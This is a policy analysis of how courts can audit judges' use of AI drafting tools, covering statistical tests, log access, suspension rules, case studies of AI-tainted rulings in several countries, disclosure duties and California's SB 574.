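The log records how long a draft was open before the judge signed it. A long time doesn't prove that she read the draft, since she may have left it open while doing something else, but a very short time can be more informative. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word draft takes 12 minutes to read, so a judge who signs it after 40 seconds has not read it all on that screen, though she may have read a printed copy.

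A sharp rise in the number of decisions a judge issues can also be a warning sign, though a cruder one. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a Brazilian judge whose output reportedly rose from about 80 decisions a month to 969 in August 2024. Assuming 22 eight-hour working days, that is less than 11 minutes per decision. Inspectors who investigated possible misuse of AI found rulings without reasoning, unexamined evidence and precedents that did not exist.

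Volume is harder to interpret for a whole court. In *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, Depieri and Meier report that a labour court's tool, Galileu, drafted 1,954 decisions in April 2025, and they doubt that people properly check all such drafts. Their doubt is reasonable, but the total can't confirm it. If 100 judges shared the work, each had about one draft per working day; if ten did, each had about eleven per day.

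### Detecting a change in outcomes

The fifth measure is whether the assistant changes who wins. The court can test this by choosing at random which cases get the assistant, then comparing how often claimants win with and without it. Comparing win rates before and after the assistant was introduced could mislead, because the later cases may be stronger.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the shift and on how much risk of error the court accepts. The usual choice is a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. These choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula:

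cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The court therefore needs about 3,120 cases in all. If ten judges together decide 600 similar claims a month, the trial takes just over five months. One judge with 60 claims a month would need more than four years, so this measure can't show whether an individual judge has begun to follow the software.

The required number of cases rises quickly as the shift gets smaller. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% takes about 380 cases per group, while detecting a change from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800. A court that stopped at 400 per group would miss a five-point shift about 70% of the time, so failing to find a shift would not justify announcing that the assistant had made no difference.

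The calculation also assumes that chance assigns each case separately. If the court gives the assistant to some judges and not others, it may end up comparing lenient judges with strict ones. The court then has to multiply the sample by a correction:

correction = 1 + (cases per judge − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from which judge heard the case. With 156 cases per judge and a ρ of 0.02 (an invented value), the correction is 4.1, so the trial would need about 6,400 cases in each group, from 41 judges instead of ten.

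The grant rate can stay steady even if the assistant changes many rulings. If it turned 8% of cases from losses into wins and another 8% from wins into losses, a 50% grant rate would stay at 50%, although 16% of rulings had changed. The court should therefore also compare the groups by type of case, sum in dispute and whether each party had a lawyer, and it should choose those comparisons in advance.

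A real shift is not necessarily harmful, because the assistant may have corrected a mistake that judges often made. A blind re-examination of rulings, as suggested for Shenzhen, would help the court determine whether the shift was harmful.

### Whether random access is fair to the parties

In a randomized trial of the assistant, two people with identical claims could get different procedures by chance. Parties in the group without the assistant would be worse off if it helps judges, and those in the other group would be worse off if it misleads them. A party might reasonably object to being part of an experiment when she came to court for a ruling.

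The objection to assigning the assistant at random is weaker than it first appears. Many courts already assign cases to judges by lot, even though judges can differ by more than five percentage points. If nobody knows whether the assistant improves rulings, the court isn't knowingly treating either group worse. Giving everyone the assistant at once would also be an experiment, but without a comparison group, so a harmful effect could continue for years.

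Randomising is justified only when there is real doubt about which procedure is better. A court should not withhold a tool that it already knows prevents wrongful default judgments, or randomly expose people to one that failed its tests before release. It should be much more cautious where someone's liberty is at stake. In both groups, the judge should read the file and decide for herself. The court should announce the experiment publicly and set a rule for stopping it early.

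If a court can't install the assistant everywhere at once, it can choose at random which courtrooms get it first. Everyone gets it eventually, and nobody loses access that the court could have given them. But randomizing courtrooms instead of cases requires a larger sample.

### Planting errors to see who notices

Galf (2026) interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who uses AI to cope with a huge volume of repetitive civil cases, for *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*. He said that he was not delegating blindly and had always insisted that his team check everything. That may be so, but people can sincerely believe they check everything and still miss many errors. A *seeded-error test* measures this by placing known mistakes in AI output and counting how many the reviewer catches.

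Suppose a court plants 60 errors and its reviewers catch 48, or 80%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is wide, from roughly 68% to 88%. If the court had set a minimum of 75%, it could not tell from this result whether its reviewers had met it. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take around 250 planted errors.

The average may also hide the weakness that matters most. Here is one way the 60 errors could break down (invented figures):

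| Planted error | Caught | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, name or sum | 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| Statement attributed to the wrong party | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Missing defence or misread law | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |

These reviewers proofread well but miss nearly half of the errors that could decide a case. The pattern is plausible, since the online workers who checked emissions figures also caught far more swapped digits than errors of understanding. A court that planted only wrong dates would overestimate its reviewers, so it should also include summaries that omit a decisive paragraph, such as paragraph twelve of Mrs Dunn's defence.

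The test also needs plenty of correct output because the court must count false alarms. A reviewer who marks everything as wrong catches all 60 errors. The court should also spread the errors over many reviewers and files. If two reviewers supplied all 60 answers, the range of 68% to 88% would be weak evidence of how well their colleagues catch errors.

The court should never plant errors in live cases, even though they would give the most realistic results. With a catch rate of 80%, 12 of the 60 planted errors would have ended up in real rulings. Removing the errors just before the judge signs would not be enough, because a false statement in a summary may already have affected which questions she asked at the hearing. The court would also be deceiving its own judge about somebody's case.

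Closed files avoid this if the reviewer did not work on the original case and the court uses copies with the names changed. Simulated files are safer still for confidential matters, but a lawyer has to make them as long and untidy as real ones. Reviewers should use the normal software under the usual time limits. They will probably be more careful than usual because they know it's a test, so the court should treat the result as optimistic.

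### Reading the logs without supervising the judge

A judge's requests can reveal what she thinks long before she rules. She may type "is there any answer to this defence?" and reject the idea an hour later. In the past, such a thought might have stayed in her notes or in a conversation with her clerk. If the court president can read the log of her requests, it could, like China's deviation alerts, become a way to press judges towards popular or convenient rulings. Judges who fear this will use a private chatbot instead, and the log will show perfect compliance because it omits those requests.

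But if the logs were sealed completely, people would have to trust that the boundary was being kept. The court can limit the danger by restricting what auditors ask. An auditor may ask whether the judge recorded her reasons before she opened the draft, which is a question about procedure, but should leave the question of whether she was right about the email to an appeal court.

Auditors can do most checks without reading a judge's words, because software can count late decisions, missing records and very short review times. To check delegation and editing, they need to read a sample of conversations, but they can wait until the case and any appeal are over, and use codes in place of names. The codes still let them see if a judge delegates in nearly every case.

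Codes do little to protect a judge's identity in a court with only one family judge. Small courts should pool their samples, and published figures should cover groups of perhaps ten or more judges.

Linking a code to a judge's name should require both evidence of a serious problem, such as invented precedents in signed rulings, and approval by a panel of judges from another court. The judge should learn of the request and be able to respond. A high delegation rate alone should lead first to a private conversation or training.

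Under Article 40 of the National Council of Justice's rules, the national committee's monitoring is not disciplinary, but the committee may report violations to an authority that can act on them. Article 12 gives the bar, prosecutors, public lawyers and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports. This is sensible, provided the reports contain totals and findings but not the judges' own messages. The parties' representatives can then challenge a weak audit without reading the judges' deliberations.

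Brazil's rule for privately purchased tools is less carefully designed. Judges who buy their own AI subscriptions must periodically report their use to the local oversight office. That office also investigates judges, so they have a reason to report as little as possible.

### Who should hold the logs

An audit unit under a judicial council or another independent body would be a better holder of the recorded conversations than the supplier or the head of the court. The unit should have its own budget and no say over judges' promotions. The supplier should not have the only copy, because it has a commercial interest in the results, and the head of the court should not control access. The court's technical staff can run the storage, but encryption should prevent them from reading the conversations, and the system should log every time an auditor opens one.

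Article 20 of the Brazilian resolution requires AI systems that courts buy to offer options for not storing prompts or for deleting them. This protects confidential files from the supplier, but a court that switched storage off everywhere would lose the evidence of what its judges had asked. A court can protect the files and keep the evidence by first saving its own encrypted copy of the prompts and forbidding the supplier to keep them. The court should keep that copy at least until the time for appeals has passed and the audit is complete, then delete it on a fixed date.

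### When to switch the tool off

Article 8 of the resolution allows immediate or scheduled suspension if a tool proves discriminatory or incompatible with the resolution's principles, and requires courts to abandon it if they can't remove the bias. It sets no numerical thresholds. A court should set its own before the first audit, because it will be tempted to excuse a bad result from a tool that everyone has come to rely on. The thresholds below are suggestions, not established standards.

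| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A judge could open a draft before recording a decision, in a court that forbids this | Suspend drafting at once |
| More than 1% of AI-assisted rulings have incomplete logs | Suspend the affected function until logging works |
| The supplier changed the model without a new test | Return to the tested version, or suspend |
| The whole 95% range for caught errors is below the court's minimum | Suspend the outputs that reviewers failed to check properly |
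| The range includes the minimum | Run a larger test |
| Delegation or adoption rises sharply | Read a sample of conversations and drafts within a month |
| The grant rate shifts | Have judges re-examine a sample without knowing which cases used the assistant |

One early draft is enough to suspend the assistant, because the software is supposed to make early drafts impossible and a single case proves that the lock has failed. A court needs more evidence before acting on a change in a rate. If it checked all five measures every month at the 5% level, it would run 60 tests a year and could expect about three false alarms even if nothing had changed. If each false alarm shut the assistant down, judges would soon stop trusting the audit.

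The court should suspend only the faulty function. A drafting fault, for example, is no reason to stop transcribing hearings. Before the court restores the function, someone outside the team that repaired it should repeat the failed test with new files. Meanwhile, the court can use the log to find the rulings the fault may have affected.

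## Dealing with rulings in which the boundary was crossed

Logs can reveal that an assistant crossed the boundary, but in the best-documented cases somebody noticed the AI's work in the ruling itself. Reading rulings is a good way to catch invented citations, because anyone can look them up. *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a researcher's database of 1,641 legal decisions involving material made up by generative AI, most often fake citations. Nobody could compile a similar list of delegated judgments by reading rulings, because a competent paragraph looks the same whether its conclusion came from a judge or a model.

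### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

On 30 June 2025, the chambers of Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, released a decision in a case about the company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without telling anyone. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals wrote that his chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, but that he had told staff and interns about the ban only orally.

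Three weeks later, the chambers of Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with Perplexity, an AI search tool. In a letter quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Wingate wrote that the clerk used the tool as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case docket. The draft went out before the lawyers in his chambers had reviewed it.

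The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says that the two orders between them misquoted state law, named people who had nothing to do with the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled* reports that the parties noticed and both judges withdrew their rulings.

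Withdrawing the rulings was the right response to their false quotations, but it did not require anyone to establish who had decided the cases. If ChatGPT had given the intern only genuine rulings, all favouring one side, the parties would have had nothing to complain about and the decision would probably still stand.

Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned both judges, said it ultimately doesn't matter whether an intern or a clerk made the mistake, since a lawyer can't blame a paralegal for a bad brief (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). He is right about who is responsible, but a court still needs to know what went wrong to prevent a repeat. Neals already had a ban, which the intern ignored. Wingate had a review process, but nothing stopped a draft from reaching the docket without review.

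### A leftover sentence in an Argentine conviction

On 4 June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The main evidence was security camera footage and an expert's comparison of the images with the defendant and his car. The defence wanted both excluded, partly because it could not check any formal record of how police obtained the footage. Point IV of the judgment rejected these objections. Just above it was a sentence that translates as "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

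The defence had appealed on other grounds. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the judges of the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel explain that they themselves found the sentence that revealed the judge's use of AI, while checking the ruling's reasons. They admitted that they would never have discovered the AI use without it.

They did not know which chatbot he had used or what he had asked it. "Re-edited" implies that there was an earlier version of point IV. The judge might have written that version himself and asked for a tidier one, which would be close to proofreading, or the chatbot might have written both, which could be adjudication.

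The appeal chamber treated this uncertainty as a reason to annul the conviction. The judge had used AI on a central question and recorded nothing about it, so neither the parties nor the chamber could trace his reasoning. He had also signed the judgment without noticing the chatbot's sentence, which suggested that he had not properly checked the text. The chamber thought he had probably delegated the decision. It also annulled the trial, ordered a new one before a different judge and referred the matter to the province's highest court. Giammalva Bonfigli (2026) describes this in *Copiar y pegar* as the first Argentine ruling annulled over AI use.

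Prosecutors complained, and on 13 March 2026, five months after the annulment, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that appeal courts review the reasons a judge states, not how he arrived at them. His deliberation is secret, and he has no duty to list the tools he used. Chubut's rules on AI are compulsory, but breaking them invalidates a ruling only if the breach seriously infringed a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. The court sent the case back to the appeal chamber, with new judges, to decide the defendant's original objections.

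This approach has advantages. If any trace of a chatbot were enough to annul a conviction, witnesses might have to testify again because a judge had used one to correct his punctuation. The new panel can also check for itself whether point IV states the law correctly.

But the same court insists that human control must be "real, critical" and come before the ruling, and its test gives a defendant almost no way to show that the judge failed to exercise that control. He would have to prove harm from a process that nobody had to record and that the judge may keep secret.

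### ChatGPT's answers in a Colombian ruling

In Colombia, the mother of an autistic boy asked the courts to make his health insurer waive certain charges and cover his transport to therapy. The second judge to hear the case put legal questions about autistic children's health rights to ChatGPT, then copied the questions and answers into his ruling in the boy's favor. His use of ChatGPT was therefore visible in the ruling, and the Constitutional Court chose to review the case because of it.

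In *La inteligencia artificial (IA) no puede sustituir al juez* (2024), the Corte Constitucional explains that the ruling was valid because the judge had reached his decision and the grounds for it before he consulted ChatGPT, so the software had not replaced him. He had protected the boy's privacy by entering no personal data. But he had not fully met two other duties the court set out: to say clearly how and where he had used AI, and to verify its output.

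The court upheld most of the ruling, added transport that the lower courts had left out, and ordered the body that runs the judiciary to write guidance on generative AI. It did not make the family start the case again over the judge's method.

The timing of a judge's chatbot use is a better test than whether the text came from a machine, but it needs good evidence. The questions and answers appeared at the end of the ruling, but that doesn't show when the judge asked the questions, because a judge could consult a chatbot first and paste its answers in last.

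Timing also leaves open who supplied the reasons, which are part of adjudication too.

### A British judge who explained what he had done

In the British example, the judge voluntarily disclosed his use of AI and does not appear to have crossed the boundary. In August 2025, Judge Christopher McNall had to decide which documents the UK tax authority, HMRC, must hand over in eleven linked appeals worth about £15 million. In the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber)'s *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), he reported using Microsoft's Copilot Chat, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as first drafts, checked them for accuracy and did not use AI for legal research.

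He also explained that the case suited this approach because it was a procedural dispute he could decide from the parties' written arguments, without having to assess any witness's credibility. He relied on a test from a higher tribunal, under which a fair reading of the decision must show that the judge brought independent judgment to the issues.

The decision reads as though McNall made it himself. He rejected some of HMRC's objections, refused the taxpayers' request for its internal documents and chose a middle course on correspondence. But a model could also have proposed that compromise, so the text is only modest evidence of who chose it. Because McNall disclosed that he worked partly from summaries, the parties would have reason to suspect the summary if the decision left out one of their main arguments.

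### Four tests applied to one ruling

Suppose the judge in Mrs Dunn's case opens an AI-drafted judgment before deciding. The draft holds that her email acknowledged the debt and orders her to pay £8,400. The judge changes a few words and signs it. The reasons are fluent and legally arguable, and the judgment doesn't mention AI.

| Source of the test | Question | Evidence needed | Likely result for this judgment |
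|---|---|---|---|
| Esquel appeal chamber | Can others trace how the judge used AI? | A record of requests and replies | Annulled, if anyone finds out |
| Colombian Constitutional Court | Did the judge decide before using AI? | A decision with a reliable timestamp | Invalid, if anyone finds out |
| Chubut's highest court | Are the stated reasons adequate, and did a party suffer serious harm? | The ruling, and proof of harm | Stands |
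| British tribunals | Does a fair reading show independent judgment? | The ruling | Probably stands |

The Esquel and Colombian tests are rightly about how the judge worked, but they depend on records that may not exist. An appeal court can apply the other two tests by reading the ruling, but a language model can write a ruling that passes both.

Giammalva Bonfigli argues that courts should ask whether anyone can verify the judge's critical control over the text, whether a human or an AI drafted it. He points out that some judges sign human assistants' drafts without reading them. With a human draft, the evidence of control is indirect: whether the ruling fits the file and the court's earlier cases, whether it contains gross errors, and whether the judge can explain it aloud. None of this proves that she thought the case through, but a court can at least make her control of an AI draft as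 easy to check as her control of a human one.

A log of the order in which a judge worked would be better evidence than an oral explanation that she reached the conclusion herself, since a judge who has read a persuasive draft may be able to defend it well without having done so. The log would provide the evidence needed to apply the Colombian test, and if only an independent auditor read it, it would largely preserve the secrecy that Chubut's highest court wants to protect.

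### Choosing a remedy

The remedy should depend on what the AI contributed. The following scheme is a suggestion, and national law may not allow all of it.

| What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A false citation or quotation that made no difference to the result | Correct the ruling and tell the parties |
| A false citation that supported the result | Withdraw the ruling and decide the point again after hearing the parties |
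| The judge adopted the model's outcome without deciding the case herself | Annul the ruling and give the case to another judge |
| The judge decided first but broke the court's AI rules | Keep the ruling and deal with her conduct separately |
| The judge used AI on a decisive point and the required record is missing | Have another judge decide that point afresh |

If a judge adopted the model's outcome, a different judge needs to decide the case again. The first judge has already read a finished argument for one side and signed it, so she would find it hard to start again with an open mind.

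The last row differs from the position in Chubut, where the defendant has to show harm. The judge and the court control the record, so the party should not lose because the record is missing. But the remedy should be no larger than the problem. In Esquel, another judge could have reconsidered the objections to the footage and the expert's report without hearing the whole trial again. A new trial or an acquittal would have been necessary only if that judge had excluded evidence on which the conviction depended.

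Disciplining a judge serves a different purpose from giving a party a new decision. Giammalva Bonfigli notes that the referral of the Esquel judge's conduct remained in effect after the reversal, so he could still face consequences even if the conviction stands. Those consequences may make other judges more careful, but the defendant still wouldn't know whether a person weighed his objections. A party may also need a new decision when the judge made an honest mistake that deserves no punishment.

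### Whether to tell the parties

Most of these remedies require someone to find out that the judge used AI. Brazil's Resolution 615 lets the judge choose whether to mention AI use in the ruling, although the court must register it internally. In May 2026, Mihalovich and Johnson reported in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* that courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing a tool that drafts orders and writes research memos, and that people with cases there would not know whether it had been used on theirs.

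The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that a party cannot contest something she doesn't know about. Mrs Dunn knows her defence well, so if she saw the one-page summary before the hearing, she could quickly spot that paragraph twelve was missing. If she learned of the summary only from the judgment, she would have to appeal to contest it. If she never learned of it, she would probably assume that the judge had read her defence and rejected it. Disclosure can also deter careless use, because a judge who must describe what the software did has a reason to keep track of it.

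Opponents of disclosure fear needless appeals. Suppose a court gives 10,000 rulings a year, parties appeal 200 of them, and AI helped with 6,000 (all invented figures). If disclosure prompted appeals in just 1% of the AI-assisted cases that would not otherwise have been appealed, parties would file about 60 more appeals, an increase of about 30%. Many appellants might complain only that the judge had used AI. The law could reduce such appeals by stating that AI use alone is not a ground of appeal.

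The other serious objection is that disclosure intrudes on deliberation. Chubut's highest court reasons that a judge who had to account for every source she considered and rejected would be less free to think. This argument is persuasive for the questions she asks an assistant, but much weaker for its summary of the defence, which contains none of her thinking. A court can disclose the summary and keep the questions private.

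If every judgment ended with a general notice such as "The court may have used AI", Mrs Dunn would learn nothing about her own case. The Colombian Constitutional Court asks judges to disclose what they used, how extensively they used it, and where the result appears in the decision. For Mrs Dunn, a useful notice might read: "Software summarised the defence before the hearing, and both parties received the summary. The judge recorded her decision and reasons before software drafted paragraphs 1 to 9." She could check the first sentence herself, and an auditor could check the second against the log.

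Courts need not disclose the use of software for every clerical task. A notice that software booked the hearing room would distract from what matters. Disclosure should cover preparatory work on the case, and the parties should get summaries early enough to correct them.

### California's SB 574

The June 2026 version of California's Senate Bill 574 would have required judicial officers to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that this requirement covered both civil and criminal cases. Legislators then agreed to replace it with a requirement that the state's Judicial Council review its existing standard on judges' AI use every two years.

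The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), still requires a public review of the standard but no longer sets a two-year interval. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, following California's usual timetable. It treats the people in a dispute very differently from one another.

| Person | Limits on AI use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
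| Attorney | Must not delegate the practice of law to generative AI, and must personally verify every citation in papers she is responsible for filing | Must tell the court about AI use for all documents submitted to it |
| Arbitrator | Must not delegate any part of the decision-making process to it | Must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record and, as far as practical, let them comment |
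| Judge | No new limits | No new duty; the existing standard asks judges to consider disclosing AI use in content for the public |

In California, a lawyer must disclose to the judge that AI was used to write a motion, but the judge does not have to disclose to the lawyer that AI was used to write the ruling on it.

The arbitrator's rule is the most useful model for courts because it lets the parties respond before the decision. However, it does not cover material from inside the record, so an arbitrator could rely on a summary of Mrs Dunn's defence without telling her. The dropped disclosure duty for judges would have covered the summary if the judge had relied on it in research or drafting, but a plain statement that she had relied on AI would not have revealed the missing paragraph.

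### Why a human reviewer makes a decision seem fair

Some people worry that disclosure would damage trust in the courts. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from two experiments with 7,651 participants. They judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. In an earlier version, described in NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to these descriptions and varied whether the human review was thorough or brief.

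Participants saw decisions made by an algorithm alone as less fair than those made by humans. Adding even minimal human review removed this gap overall. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

This gives courts some reason to think they can admit to using AI without losing much public trust, if a person has the final say. The evidence is indirect, because people were rating cases described to them, not cases they had lost. A defendant who has just been sent to prison may care much more than they did about how long the judge spent on the file.

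The result is also a warning about what Chen and colleagues call "human-washing", in which a token human check makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose one judge studies 100 files and rejects the software's recommendation in 15 of them, while another signs all 100 recommendations after glancing at each (invented figures). If people rate both procedures as equally fair, we cannot tell from their ratings that the second judge decided nothing. Participants were judging a description of the procedure, and a reviewer who can reject recommendations fits that description even if she never does.

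A court that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that a signature was enough. A notice that "a judge reviewed this decision" has the same weakness, because it may reassure Mrs Dunn without giving her anything to check.
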